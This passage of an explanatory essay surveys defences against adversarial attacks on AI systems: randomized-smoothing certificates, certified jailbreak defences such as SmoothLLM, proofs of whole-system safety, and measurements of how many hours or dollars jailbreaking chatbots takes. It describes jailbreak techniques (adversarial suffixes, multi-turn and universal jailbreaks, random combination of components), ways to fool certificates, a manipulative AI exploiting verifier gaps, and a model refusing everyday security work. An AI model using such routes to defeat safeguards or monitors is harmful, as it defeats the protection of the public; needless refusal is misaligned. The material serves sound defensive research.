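For example, let σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, R is about 1.16. An attacker who moves the input by 1.0 shifts the cloud by two standard deviations, and A still gets at least Φ(0.33), or 63 per cent, of the votes. If the attacker moves the input by 1.3, A's share can fall to 39 per cent, and A can lose. Cohen and colleagues note that a move of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255.

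No one could prove a larger radius from p alone, because the worst-case f is consistent with p. Real networks are usually more robust than this worst case. When Cohen and colleagues attacked their own certified classifier, they found adversarial examples for 17 per cent of images at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53 per cent at twice the radius.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues ran f on 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then on 100,000 fresh copies to estimate p. A standard formula turns the number of copies that received that label into a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α, which they set at 0.001. To certify p = 0.99, f has to return the label on about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies. Even if f returns it on all of them, the lower bound is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or about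 0.99993, so the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, or 3.2σ with 10,000 copies.

Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds, while a prediction without a certificate, from 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds. The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. On ImageNet it was 49 per cent at radius 0.5, 37 per cent at 1.0 and 19 per cent at 2.0. No other certified defence could handle ImageNet in 2019.

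### Certified accuracy in 2026

Progress since then has been slow. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy on ImageNet of 24.8 per cent at radius 2.0, about six points more than in 2019, and 32.7 per cent at radius 1.5. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, the same method's certified accuracy is 44.3 per cent at radius 0.75, although it labels up to 85.4 per cent of unaltered images correctly. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that certification methods using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, still do better on ImageNet than the alternative it proposes but take 9 to 12 times as long.

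Other researchers limit the change to each pixel instead of the total distance. If the attacker may shift every pixel by 2 steps out of 255, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is 65.1 per cent, for a network that gets 79.2 per cent of unaltered images right. With 8 steps, which most people would hardly notice, the best certified accuracy it lists is 40.4 per cent, and accuracy on unaltered images falls to 54.8 per cent. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes methods based on Lipschitz bounds as the undisputed leaders at this larger limit. More data does not obviously close the gap. *LipNeXt* reports that scaling up its networks with extra training images raised accuracy on unaltered images but lowered certified accuracy.

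These figures are averages over images that nobody selected for attack. Attackers who can choose the image will choose one without a certificate, and at the larger budget most images have none. Certificates are therefore most useful where the system can refuse to act on an uncertified image, for example by passing it to a person.

### Certificates for prompts

Certificates for language models count changed characters or words, since text has no brightness to adjust. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) deletes most of a prompt at random, has a model judge whether the remainder is harmful, and repeats this many times to take a vote. Its budget is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the attacker may change. Suppose the method keeps 10 of 100 tokens each time and the attacker has changed 5. The chance that a random selection avoids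 all five is

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58

Selections that contain none of the attacker's tokens are the same as they would have been without the attack, so the attacker can influence at most 42 per cent of the votes. If more than 92 per cent of the votes on the original prompt were for "harmful", the verdict stays "harmful" whatever the five new tokens are. Keeping fewer tokens in each selection raises the chance of leaving out the attacker's tokens, but it also makes the prompt harder to judge.

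This certificate holds against an unbounded attacker, but its budget of token changes suits only attacks that start from a fixed harmful request and alter a few tokens to get it past the safeguards. If the attacker writes a new request from scratch, wrapped in a story or spread over several messages, there is no original prompt from which to count changes.

SmoothLLM, the first defence with a formal certificate against jailbreaks, depends on an assumption about the attack. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states the certificate formally for a request followed by an adversarial suffix, a string that makes the model comply. The certificate assumes that the suffix stops working once k or more of its characters change. If the random changes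 have an 80 per cent chance of disabling the suffix in each copy, they disable it in at least five of nine copies with probability 98 per cent.

SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that an attack fails once k characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds. In tests with two automated attacks, one of which builds suffixes by gradient search, success rates fell exponentially as more characters changed, but did not reach zero. The paper instead assumes that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters change, and estimates ε from the data. The resulting figures are more realistic, but they describe only the attacks in the sample. Neither version covers an attacker who writes a prompt that still works with spelling mistakes. SmoothLLM's guarantee therefore assumes a limit on the attacker's method, much as a defence tested only against gradient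 search does.

The computation needed for sampling is another obstacle. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which covers models that take images as well as text, notes that drawing tens or hundreds of thousands of samples per certificate is impractical when each sample is a generated answer. It shows how the certified radius shrinks with fewer samples, so that a developer can choose a weaker certificate that takes less computation.

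### How unconditional the certificates are

A certificate covers only perturbations within its stated budget. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a great deal, which can easily exceed a distance of 1.16. Tilting the camera can also exceed it, and in both cases a person would still read the sign correctly. Publishing the radius can also help an attacker. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) describes earlier work in which attackers searched only outside the certified radius and found adversarial examples more often than previous methods had.

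The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a classifier that mistakes a lorry for a bus may do so with a large certified radius. An attacker can sometimes succeed without changing the label. The smoothed classifier abstains when the vote is close, and Cohen and colleagues point out that a change slightly smaller than the certified radius can make it abstain most of the time. If a self-driving car stops whenever its classifier abstains, an attacker who only wants to stop the car could do so this way.

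With randomized smoothing, each certificate also has a small chance, at most α, of being wrong. At α = 0.001, a company that issues a million certificates should allow for up to a thousand false ones, and an attacker who can have the same input certified repeatedly can keep trying until a false certificate is issued. Reducing α to one in a billion fixes this with little loss of radius. With 100,000 samples, the largest radius that can be certified falls from about 3.8σ to 3.5σ, while the expected number of false certificates in a million falls to at most 0.001. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy depends little on α.

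Rounding errors are harder to anticipate. The proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers store them to a limited number of digits. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for adversarial examples in the thin gap between the true safe radius and the computed one. They found the shortest direction to the boundary, moved almost exactly the certified distance, and tried many values that differed only in their last digits. Against random linear classifiers, whose certificates should be exact, the attack succeeded about half the time when they measured the length of the change with ordinary software, and about 5 per cent of the time when they required the true length to be within the radius.

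Verification tools for neural networks failed too. Jin and colleagues first found adversarial examples for 9,671 images of handwritten digits, then used an optimisation-based verifier to check whether the network was safe at the exact distance of each example from its original image. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of the images. A bound-propagation tool, tested on a smaller network, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078. Attacks on randomized smoothing succeeded up to 21 per cent of the time, although α, the permitted probability of a false certificate, was 0.1 per cent.

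Most of these failures matter little in practice, because an attacker gains almost nothing from an adversarial example that lies inside the radius by a margin in the thirteenth decimal place. But the error in the radius reached about 1,000 in a linear classifier that Jin and colleagues built to show that errors can be large, so subtracting a small fixed margin would not reliably fix the problem. They instead replace each number with a range that is sure to contain the true value, and report the lower end of the resulting range for the radius. With this change, no attacks on the random linear classifiers succeeded.

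Randomized smoothing also needs good random numbers. Dahiya and colleagues considered an attacker who can tamper with the random number generator, for instance through a cloud provider or a software library. Their most effective attack changed only the bit that decides whether the noise is positive or negative, in some of the generator's 64-bit numbers. The noise was then skewed to one side and sampled only part of the space around the input. In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the attack inflated the certified radius by more than half for 28 per cent of the images they compared, and in one case by a factor of 81.

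Subtler versions of the attack were hard to detect. Three of NIST's standard tests for random numbers detected every tampered generator when run on a million bits. For the two least conspicuous versions, however, the tests began to work only above about 100,000 bits, though NIST's recommended minimum is 100. One of these two versions still inflated some radii 18-fold. Similar tampering has happened before. In the 2000s, the US National Security Agency got a generator with a hidden weakness into official standards.

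Even with an honest generator, the certificate depends on a computational assumption. The theorem assumes truly random noise, but computers usually stretch a short seed into a long sequence that only looks random. Making 100,000 noisy copies of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image takes about 15 billion numbers from this sequence. The estimate of p is sound only if f gives the label A about as often with these numbers as it would with true randomness. Otherwise, anyone could tell the two apart by running f and counting its answers. A generator is cryptographically secure if no efficient program can tell its output from true randomness, and the claim that a particular generator is secure is a hardness assumption.

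This assumption is mild if the defender draws a fresh secret seed for each certificate, because the classifier would have to break the generator by accident. But machine learning libraries often use faster generators that lack this protection. Dahiya and colleagues note that the generator in PyTorch, a widely used library, is based on a cipher that its designers deliberately weakened for speed. Exact verification and bound propagation avoid the problem because they use no random numbers when they check an input.

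### Proofs about whole systems

Some researchers want to extend proofs from single inputs to everything an AI system does. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control an AI more intelligent than its makers, because no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. In their plan, powerful computers would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet a safety specification, and an untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof. Dangerous equipment such as DNA synthesis machines would also require a proof to operate. Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they expect most of these programs to be ordinary code. A neural network would learn a task, and other tools would convert what it had learned into code designed for verification.

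Their argument that safety requires such certificates starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. They reason that because computers have a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it. But a proof can exist and still be far too long to write down. A computer with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, and the theorem does not guarantee a proof much shorter than a list of them. A system can therefore be safe even if nobody will ever be able to prove it. A cryptographer would dispute the argument's last step, that a sufficiently powerful attacker may well find a flaw if one exists.

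Tegmark and Omohundro rely on cryptography themselves. The secure hardware in their plan checks digital signatures before it allows an action, and erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, so these parts of the plan are secure only against attackers with limited computing power. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the physical parts have limits too, because an adversary who uses enough energy can probably destroy any hardware. They hope for designs that are provably safe "against specified levels of attack".

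Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general scheme, which they call guaranteed safe AI, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Given the world model, a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. For an AI that translates programs between programming languages, the specification might require that the new program behave like the old one and be free of certain kinds of security holes. The world model in that example includes a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do, so the guarantee depends on an attacker model.

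Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, funded a research programme along these lines. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes the original goal as building agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that can verify its safety. It adds that the agency's thinking has since changed, partly because frontier AI has advanced so fast.

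### Attacking the model instead of the proof

An attacker who cannot break a proof can look for errors in the world model or gaps in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the underlying hardware, which the proofs had left out. They also calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 90 per cent over 100 steps but 37 per cent over 1,000. The value of ε must hold under attack, so an estimate from ordinary use is not enough if the attacker can steer the system into situations that the model gets wrong.

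Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that adequate world models will be possible soon. Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proofs covered only bugs in the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Biology is much harder to model. One of the most detailed simulations of a living cell in 2022 covered 20 minutes of an unusually simple cell's life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells that interact for decades. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likewise says that proving a DNA sequence harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

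Dickson raises a further problem that better science would not solve. A proof about a machine is useful only if the machine being used matches the one in the proof, down to its circuits and without hidden changes. Checking that would require repeated physical inspections. Users of an online chatbot have no way of knowing whether the proof they receive describes the system that answers them.

Defenders reply that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than they make. Martinez Suñe points out that the specification may contain probabilities, so nobody has to guarantee a failure rate of zero. A commenter on Dickson's essay adds that the proposal for DNA machines was to prove that they cannot make certain known pathogens, which doesn't require simulating the human body. This correction is fair and makes the goal far more achievable, but it also narrows the guarantee, since an attacker with a capable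 AI system could design a pathogen that is not on the list.

Dalrymple and colleagues had answered the general objection in advance. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty and that the verifier can account for it. They also think that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the AI needs to predict only how its chosen plan will unfold, whereas the verifier has to cover every plan the AI might choose. Finally, they note that every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to prefer such a guarantee to an informal argument, but the guarantee still depends on those assumptions being true.

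People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model allow a set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do. The verifier would then have to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, one critic asks how anyone could construct such a set for human psychology. If the set includes everything a skilfully manipulated person might do, hardly any useful system will pass, but a manipulative AI can exploit whatever the set leaves out.

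The specification is open to the same kind of attack. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for harm may match human judgement in normal situations but stop matching once a powerful system optimises for the substitute. They see this as a problem for nearly every approach to AI safety, and expect AI systems to help by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict.

Theorists have also looked for limits that no specification could avoid. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible under strict definitions of all three. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and a generally intelligent system as one that always matches or exceeds human ability. A system fails the second definition if people can solve even one problem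 that it cannot. The result therefore doesn't rule out a system that sometimes declines to answer, if a developer would accept one.

Verification is most promising where the specification is short and the world model is small. Tegmark and Omohundro's first examples include a computer that nobody can log into without valid credentials. Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of the wider programme, broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but does not regard it as a substitute for making the AI itself safe. A proof that outsiders cannot break into a program does not show that the program is harmless to other systems. To prove that, the specification would have to describe every system the program might damage, including its undiscovered flaws.

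## The case for measuring how much effort an attack takes

A developer can measure how long skilled people take to jailbreak a general-purpose chatbot, even though no one has written a full safety specification for one or shown that jailbreaking it would mean solving a hard mathematical problem. Testers have rated safes for decades by how long they resist attack. A safe with the American rating TL-30 has withstood experts with common power tools for 30 minutes. They could have opened it eventually, but a jeweller can use the rating to work out how soon the guards must arrive after the alarm goes off.

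For an AI system, the corresponding claim is that attackers of a stated skill need a certain number of hours, queries or dollars to break it, and that the developer can notice them and repair the fault within that time. This is a form of concrete security in which the numbers come from experiments instead of a reduction. Its main attraction is that anyone can measure this effort on the systems people actually use. It also covers attackers who write a request from scratch, unlike a certificate that covers only a limited number of token changes.

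### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a safeguard stops 9,999 attacks out of 10,000, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and 30,000 attempts raise that to 95 per cent. When the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success per attempt is much smaller than one, the overall chance of success is roughly that product. For example, someone who makes 2^60 guesses at a cryptographic key, each with a 2^-128 chance of being right, succeeds with a probability of about 2^-68, or one in 300 billion billion.

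Chatbots are far closer to the first case. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 of them for an even chance against Astra and 12 against Neon.

Testing can't establish that p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is very small. If n independent attempts all fail, p could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, because an attacker with that chance would fail all n times about 5 per cent of the time. Showing by experiment that p is below 2^-128 would take about 10^39 failed attempts. Effort measurements can support claims about chances of one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, but they can't replace a hardness assumption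 where a system has one.

### Attempts that depend on each other

The formula can be badly wrong when attempts aren't independent. If one attack method in 10,000 works every time and the rest never work, an attacker who tries 10,000 methods picked at random has the 63 per cent chance calculated above. An attacker who picks one method at random and repeats it 10,000 times has only a one in 10,000 chance. Both make the same number of attempts, with the same average probability of success per attempt.

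Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts. The networking company Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and with attacks that continued over several messages. The longer attacks raised the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 2.19 to 11.16 per cent, about what five independent single messages would achieve. Against GPT-5.4, they raised it from 2.74 to 24.68 per cent, about what ten would achieve. However, the longer attacks succeeded less often than single messages against all three versions of Amazon's Nova.

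An attacker who needed many answers would be at a disadvantage if success on each were independent of success on the others. With a 50 per cent chance of getting each answer, someone who needs ten would get them all about once in a thousand tries. A universal jailbreak, a method that works on most requests in a subject area, removes that protection, because a method that has worked on one question will probably work on the next. Most measurements of effort therefore involve searching for universal jailbreaks.

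### Rate limits, bans and patches

A company that runs a model on its own servers can control the number of attempts. If it allows each account 100 attempts a day, one account needs 100 days to make 10,000. Bans add a cost to failure. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and a 1 in 100 chance of getting the account banned. The probability that an account succeeds before it is banned is then

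(1/10,000) / (1/10,000 + 1/100) ≈ 1 per cent

An attacker uses up about 100 accounts for each success. If the company checks identity documents, obtaining 100 accounts may be harder than writing 10,000 prompts. If anyone with an email address can register, the attacker can replace a banned account in a few minutes.

Patching shortens the useful life of a jailbreak. If each one works for only five days, an attacker who needs the model's help for 60 days has to find about 12 in succession. Patching helps less if it blocks only the exact wording the developer has seen, since a slight variation may still work.

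All three protections disappear when a developer releases a model with open weights, which means publishing the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone can then run it on their own computer. No server counts the attempts, the user has no account to lose, and the developer can't patch a copy that someone has already downloaded. The user can also leave out any separate filters that check the model's answers. Only the price of computing then limits the number of attempts, and attackers can also inspect and retrain the model. The hours an attack takes against a company's hosted service are therefore very weak evidence of how long it would take against the same model with open weights.

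### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed measurements of attack effort, for filters that read a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty for a prototype, in which the company paid outsiders for the faults they found. It invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part over what Anthropic describes as two months. They were given ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got the chatbot to answer all of them. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

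None of the 113 reports met this standard for all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the most successful participant had answered six questions across all of that participant's reports. One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a programming error that let participants read up to 128 more tokens after the filter had raised an alarm. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but the answers would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

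Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated this estimate with the participants' own reports, which may be too high. The estimate works out to about 26 hours per active participant. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour. The bounty is therefore better evidence about motivated people working part-time than about a well-funded team that spends a year on the problem.

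The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. Developers can nearly always make attacks harder by refusing more, so a figure for effort means little without a refusal rate. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked more than 95 per cent of a set of automated attacks, but the bounty participants never attacked that version. Developers still accept extra refusals in their products to make attacks harder. Anthropic expected its Fable 5 model to block penetration testing and other everyday work of security professionals until it had better ways to limit access to trusted people.

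In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system with eight levels. The Decoder reported that someone passed all eight within six days, after participants had spent a total of about 3,700 hours and sent 300,000 messages. By the end, four people had passed every level, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a true universal jailbreak.

This result is compatible with the earlier one. If people find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, then at 95 per cent confidence, finding none in 4,720 hours is consistent with any average above about 1,600 hours per jailbreak. Finding one in 3,700 hours is consistent with averages from about 660 to more than 140,000 hours. With so few successes, thousands of hours of testing give only a very rough estimate of the effort needed.

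In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used eight target questions to test successors that need less compute. Their final version refused 0.05 per cent of production traffic. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability, which took its discoverer 30 hours. A vulnerability counted as serious if the attack got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The previous generation had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, so the rate fell from about 19 per million attempts to 5. This improvement could be luck, because at the old rate 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12 per cent of the time.

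Participants in the bounty programme also missed attacks that other people could find. They found no universal jailbreak against an intermediate version, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Expert hours and dollar prices

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested leading AI systems since November 2023, measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of this testing. According to UKTN (2025), the time rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase, although every system tested remained vulnerable in some way. A 40-fold increase from ten minutes is still less than seven hours, or about one working day.

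That figure is much smaller than Anthropic's thousands of hours, partly because the two organisations counted different things. Anthropic's totals include time spent by people who found nothing. Cunningham and colleagues also report that four universal jailbreaks against the previous generation of classifiers took an average of 27 hours to find. That average has the opposite bias, since it leaves out people who tried and gave up. A developer can therefore make the same system look strong or weak by choosing which figure to publish.

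Measuring effort in dollars makes it easier to compare models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research group FAR.AI, randomly combined 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,000 candidate attacks and tested them on four leading models. A candidate counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the harmful requests in one of five subject areas. The report found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average of $278. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

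An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. It then runs a full test of about 100 requests on each remaining candidate. For chemical weapons questions put to Grok 4.5, this screening cuts the estimated cost from $719 to $102.

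The estimate goes up when the successful candidates resemble each other. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two candidates as the share of their combined components that both contain. If ten equally reliable jailbreaks all overlap by one half, they count as

10² / (10 + 90 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

independent jailbreaks, and the cost rises by a factor of 5.5. The reasoning is open to question, because someone who tries candidates in random order will come across one of the ten just as soon whether or not they are alike. The correction makes more sense as an allowance for patching, since a single patch might stop all ten.

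None of the 1,000 random candidates worked against two of the models. Using the 3/n rule, Timm and colleagues concluded with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about three in a thousand such candidates would work, and that finding one this way would cost at least $14,200. The bound applies only to attackers who search this way. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and they assumed that the attacker already has their software. The cost also depends heavily on the attacker's skill. When an experienced attacker chose 500 combinations by hand, 385 (77 per cent) were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones. The same 500 produced no universal jailbreak against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is better evidence of their strength than the dollar figure. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*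 (2026), warns that the result "is not a certificate of safety".

### From hours to a safety case

Whether 30 hours is enough depends on who the attackers are and what they want. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to help with serious harm or, if the model has that ability, that safeguards keep the ability from people who would misuse it. Measurements of how much effort an attack takes matter for the second argument.

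In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through that argument for an imaginary developer. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Specialists write harmful requests that such a person would need to make. The developer then pays a red team to try to get the system to answer them, and records how long it takes. The result is E(r), the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards.

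Let p(t) be the probability that an attacker has succeeded after t days of work. With an unguarded model, an attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days for r requests. Safeguards delay the same progress by E(r):

p_guarded( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_unguarded( r/Q )

The expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the damage from a successful one, times the average of p(t) over how long attackers persist. The developer compares this with the expected harm if nobody had released the model.

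Suppose a project needs 90 requests at three a day, and getting them past the safeguards takes another 60 days. The requests then take 90 days to complete instead of 30. If one in five attackers would persist for 30 days but only one in fifty for 90, the safeguards cut the number who complete them by a factor of ten. This calculation converts attack time into risk, but it relies on an estimate of how patient terrorists are, which red teams cannot measure.

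Clymer and colleagues assess bans separately, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. The developer leaves the red team's accounts open, tells its members when they would have been banned, and adds a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the penalty to account for illegal methods that the team can't try.

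The guarantee also includes patching. The imaginary developer pays for reports of jailbreaks, buys other jailbreaks on the black market, and updates its safeguards every 24 hours. Red-teaming continues after release, and if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the agreed limit, the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made every safeguard useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because attackers still needed time to complete their projects.

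The simulation assumes that the new jailbreak doesn't affect how many people make an attempt, or when. That seems optimistic, since news of a jailbreak could attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. Clymer and colleagues concede that the month is arbitrary and the model's figures highly uncertain. They also restrict the argument to hosted models and slow projects. Patching would come too late if an attacker could do serious damage within days, or with a handful of answers.

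Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, which is a further disadvantage for the attacker, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) advise developers of leading models not to rely on this effect in safety cases. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different strengths. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its performance on benchmarks, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7 per cent. The strongest jailbreak they tested caused almost no loss of performance.

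### Later attackers and falling prices

Critics object that an effort figure applies only to the people who took part in the test. The next attacker may be more skilled or have a better idea, and new attacks have broken many published defences that survived their designers' own tests. Clymer and colleagues try to allow for this by hiring a red team more capable than the novices they worry about and continuing the evaluation indefinitely. This approach is sensible for novices but weak for an intelligence agency, because no developer can be sure of hiring a more capable red team, and an agency would have no reason to report what it found.

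AI systems also reduce the effort an attack takes. Xint, which sells automated security testing, tried several generally available AI models on a serious flaw in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the models could not find the flaw in May 2026, but that finding it cost $43 in July and $4 in September. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the most difficult simulated network the UK AI Security Institute had built for testing hacking skills. Neither result concerns jailbreaks, and Xint has a commercial interest in its finding. But if the price of finding a jailbreak also fell about tenfold in two months, a $14,200 attack would then cost about $1,400.

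Defenders can also benefit when attacks take less effort. A developer can run automated attacks on its own model before release, and Timm and colleagues think their method could scale to millions of prompts, which would supply data for better safeguards. This doesn't fully offset the attacker's advantage, because the developer has to find and fix every serious weakness, while an attacker needs only one. A limit on attempts should remain more reliable than an estimate of the hours an attack takes. AI can write 10,000 prompts in the time a person takes to write one, but it can't make a company accept more than 100 a day from one account, and identity checks still make it harder to open a hundred accounts. The developer still has to keep measuring how many attempts an attack takes, since a more skilled attacker needs fewer.

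### Jailbreaks that spread

A stolen cryptographic key usually exposes only the people who rely on it, but a universal jailbreak works for anyone who has a copy, so others can use it without repeating the work of finding it. The effort of a typical criminal therefore matters less than the combined effort of everyone who tries, including hobbyists who mean no harm. If a thousand hobbyists each spent five hours on a new model over a weekend, they would put in more time than Anthropic's bounty participants did in two months.

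Publication also alerts the developer, who can then patch the fault. Patches appear to have become more effective but are still incomplete. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports tests by 0DIN, another bounty programme. 0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks against Claude Opus 4.7, 91 against Opus 4.8, and 11 against Fable 5 on its release day, all of them already known. The true number for Fable 5 was probably higher, because 0DIN lost access to the model before its testers had finished.

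They lost access because Anthropic had disabled Fable 5, which Hall attributes to a single jailbreak that spread online and attracted regulators' attention. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* later reported that the restrictions had ended. A developer can respond to a jailbreak by withdrawing a hosted model, but everyone who depends on the model then loses access, so the developer needs to know how serious the jailbreak is. Kovacs also describes how Anthropic responded to a researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company concluded that some of the researcher's examples had not come from the model, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to score jailbreaks by how much ability they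 give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Software companies already use a similar scoring system to decide which flaws to fix first.

Patching does little against someone who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret. The developer may still notice unusual traffic, or buy the jailbreak if its owner offers it for sale. Neither is certain, so how long a secret jailbreak keeps working is the least well-measured part of an effort-based guarantee.

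Attackers can also choose which model to attack. Timm and colleagues warn that a terrorist stopped by one company's safeguards can look for a weaker model. If two models can give the same dangerous help, and one costs $58 to break while the other costs more than $14,200, the attacker will choose the cheaper one. Stronger safeguards on the second model therefore reduce the danger only when it can give help that the first cannot.

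## Can a classifier be safe only because attacks are hard to compute?

Attack effort has to be measured again whenever attackers improve. Basing a classifier's safety on a hardness assumption would avoid this, and Garg and colleagues built a classifier that does so. It has many adversarial examples, but a polynomial-time attacker who could find them could also forge digital signatures. Whether this helps with ordinary image classifiers or chatbots depends on which part of the design is hard to attack.

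### Signing the input

The construction starts from any classifier h that is accurate on ordinary inputs but easy to fool. Say h labels pictures, and an attacker can make it mislabel a picture by flipping 20 well-chosen bits. In the new task, every input contains a picture, a signature on the picture, and the public key for checking it. The new classifier checks the signature first. If the signature is valid, the classifier runs h on the picture and returns the label. Otherwise it flags the input and returns no label.

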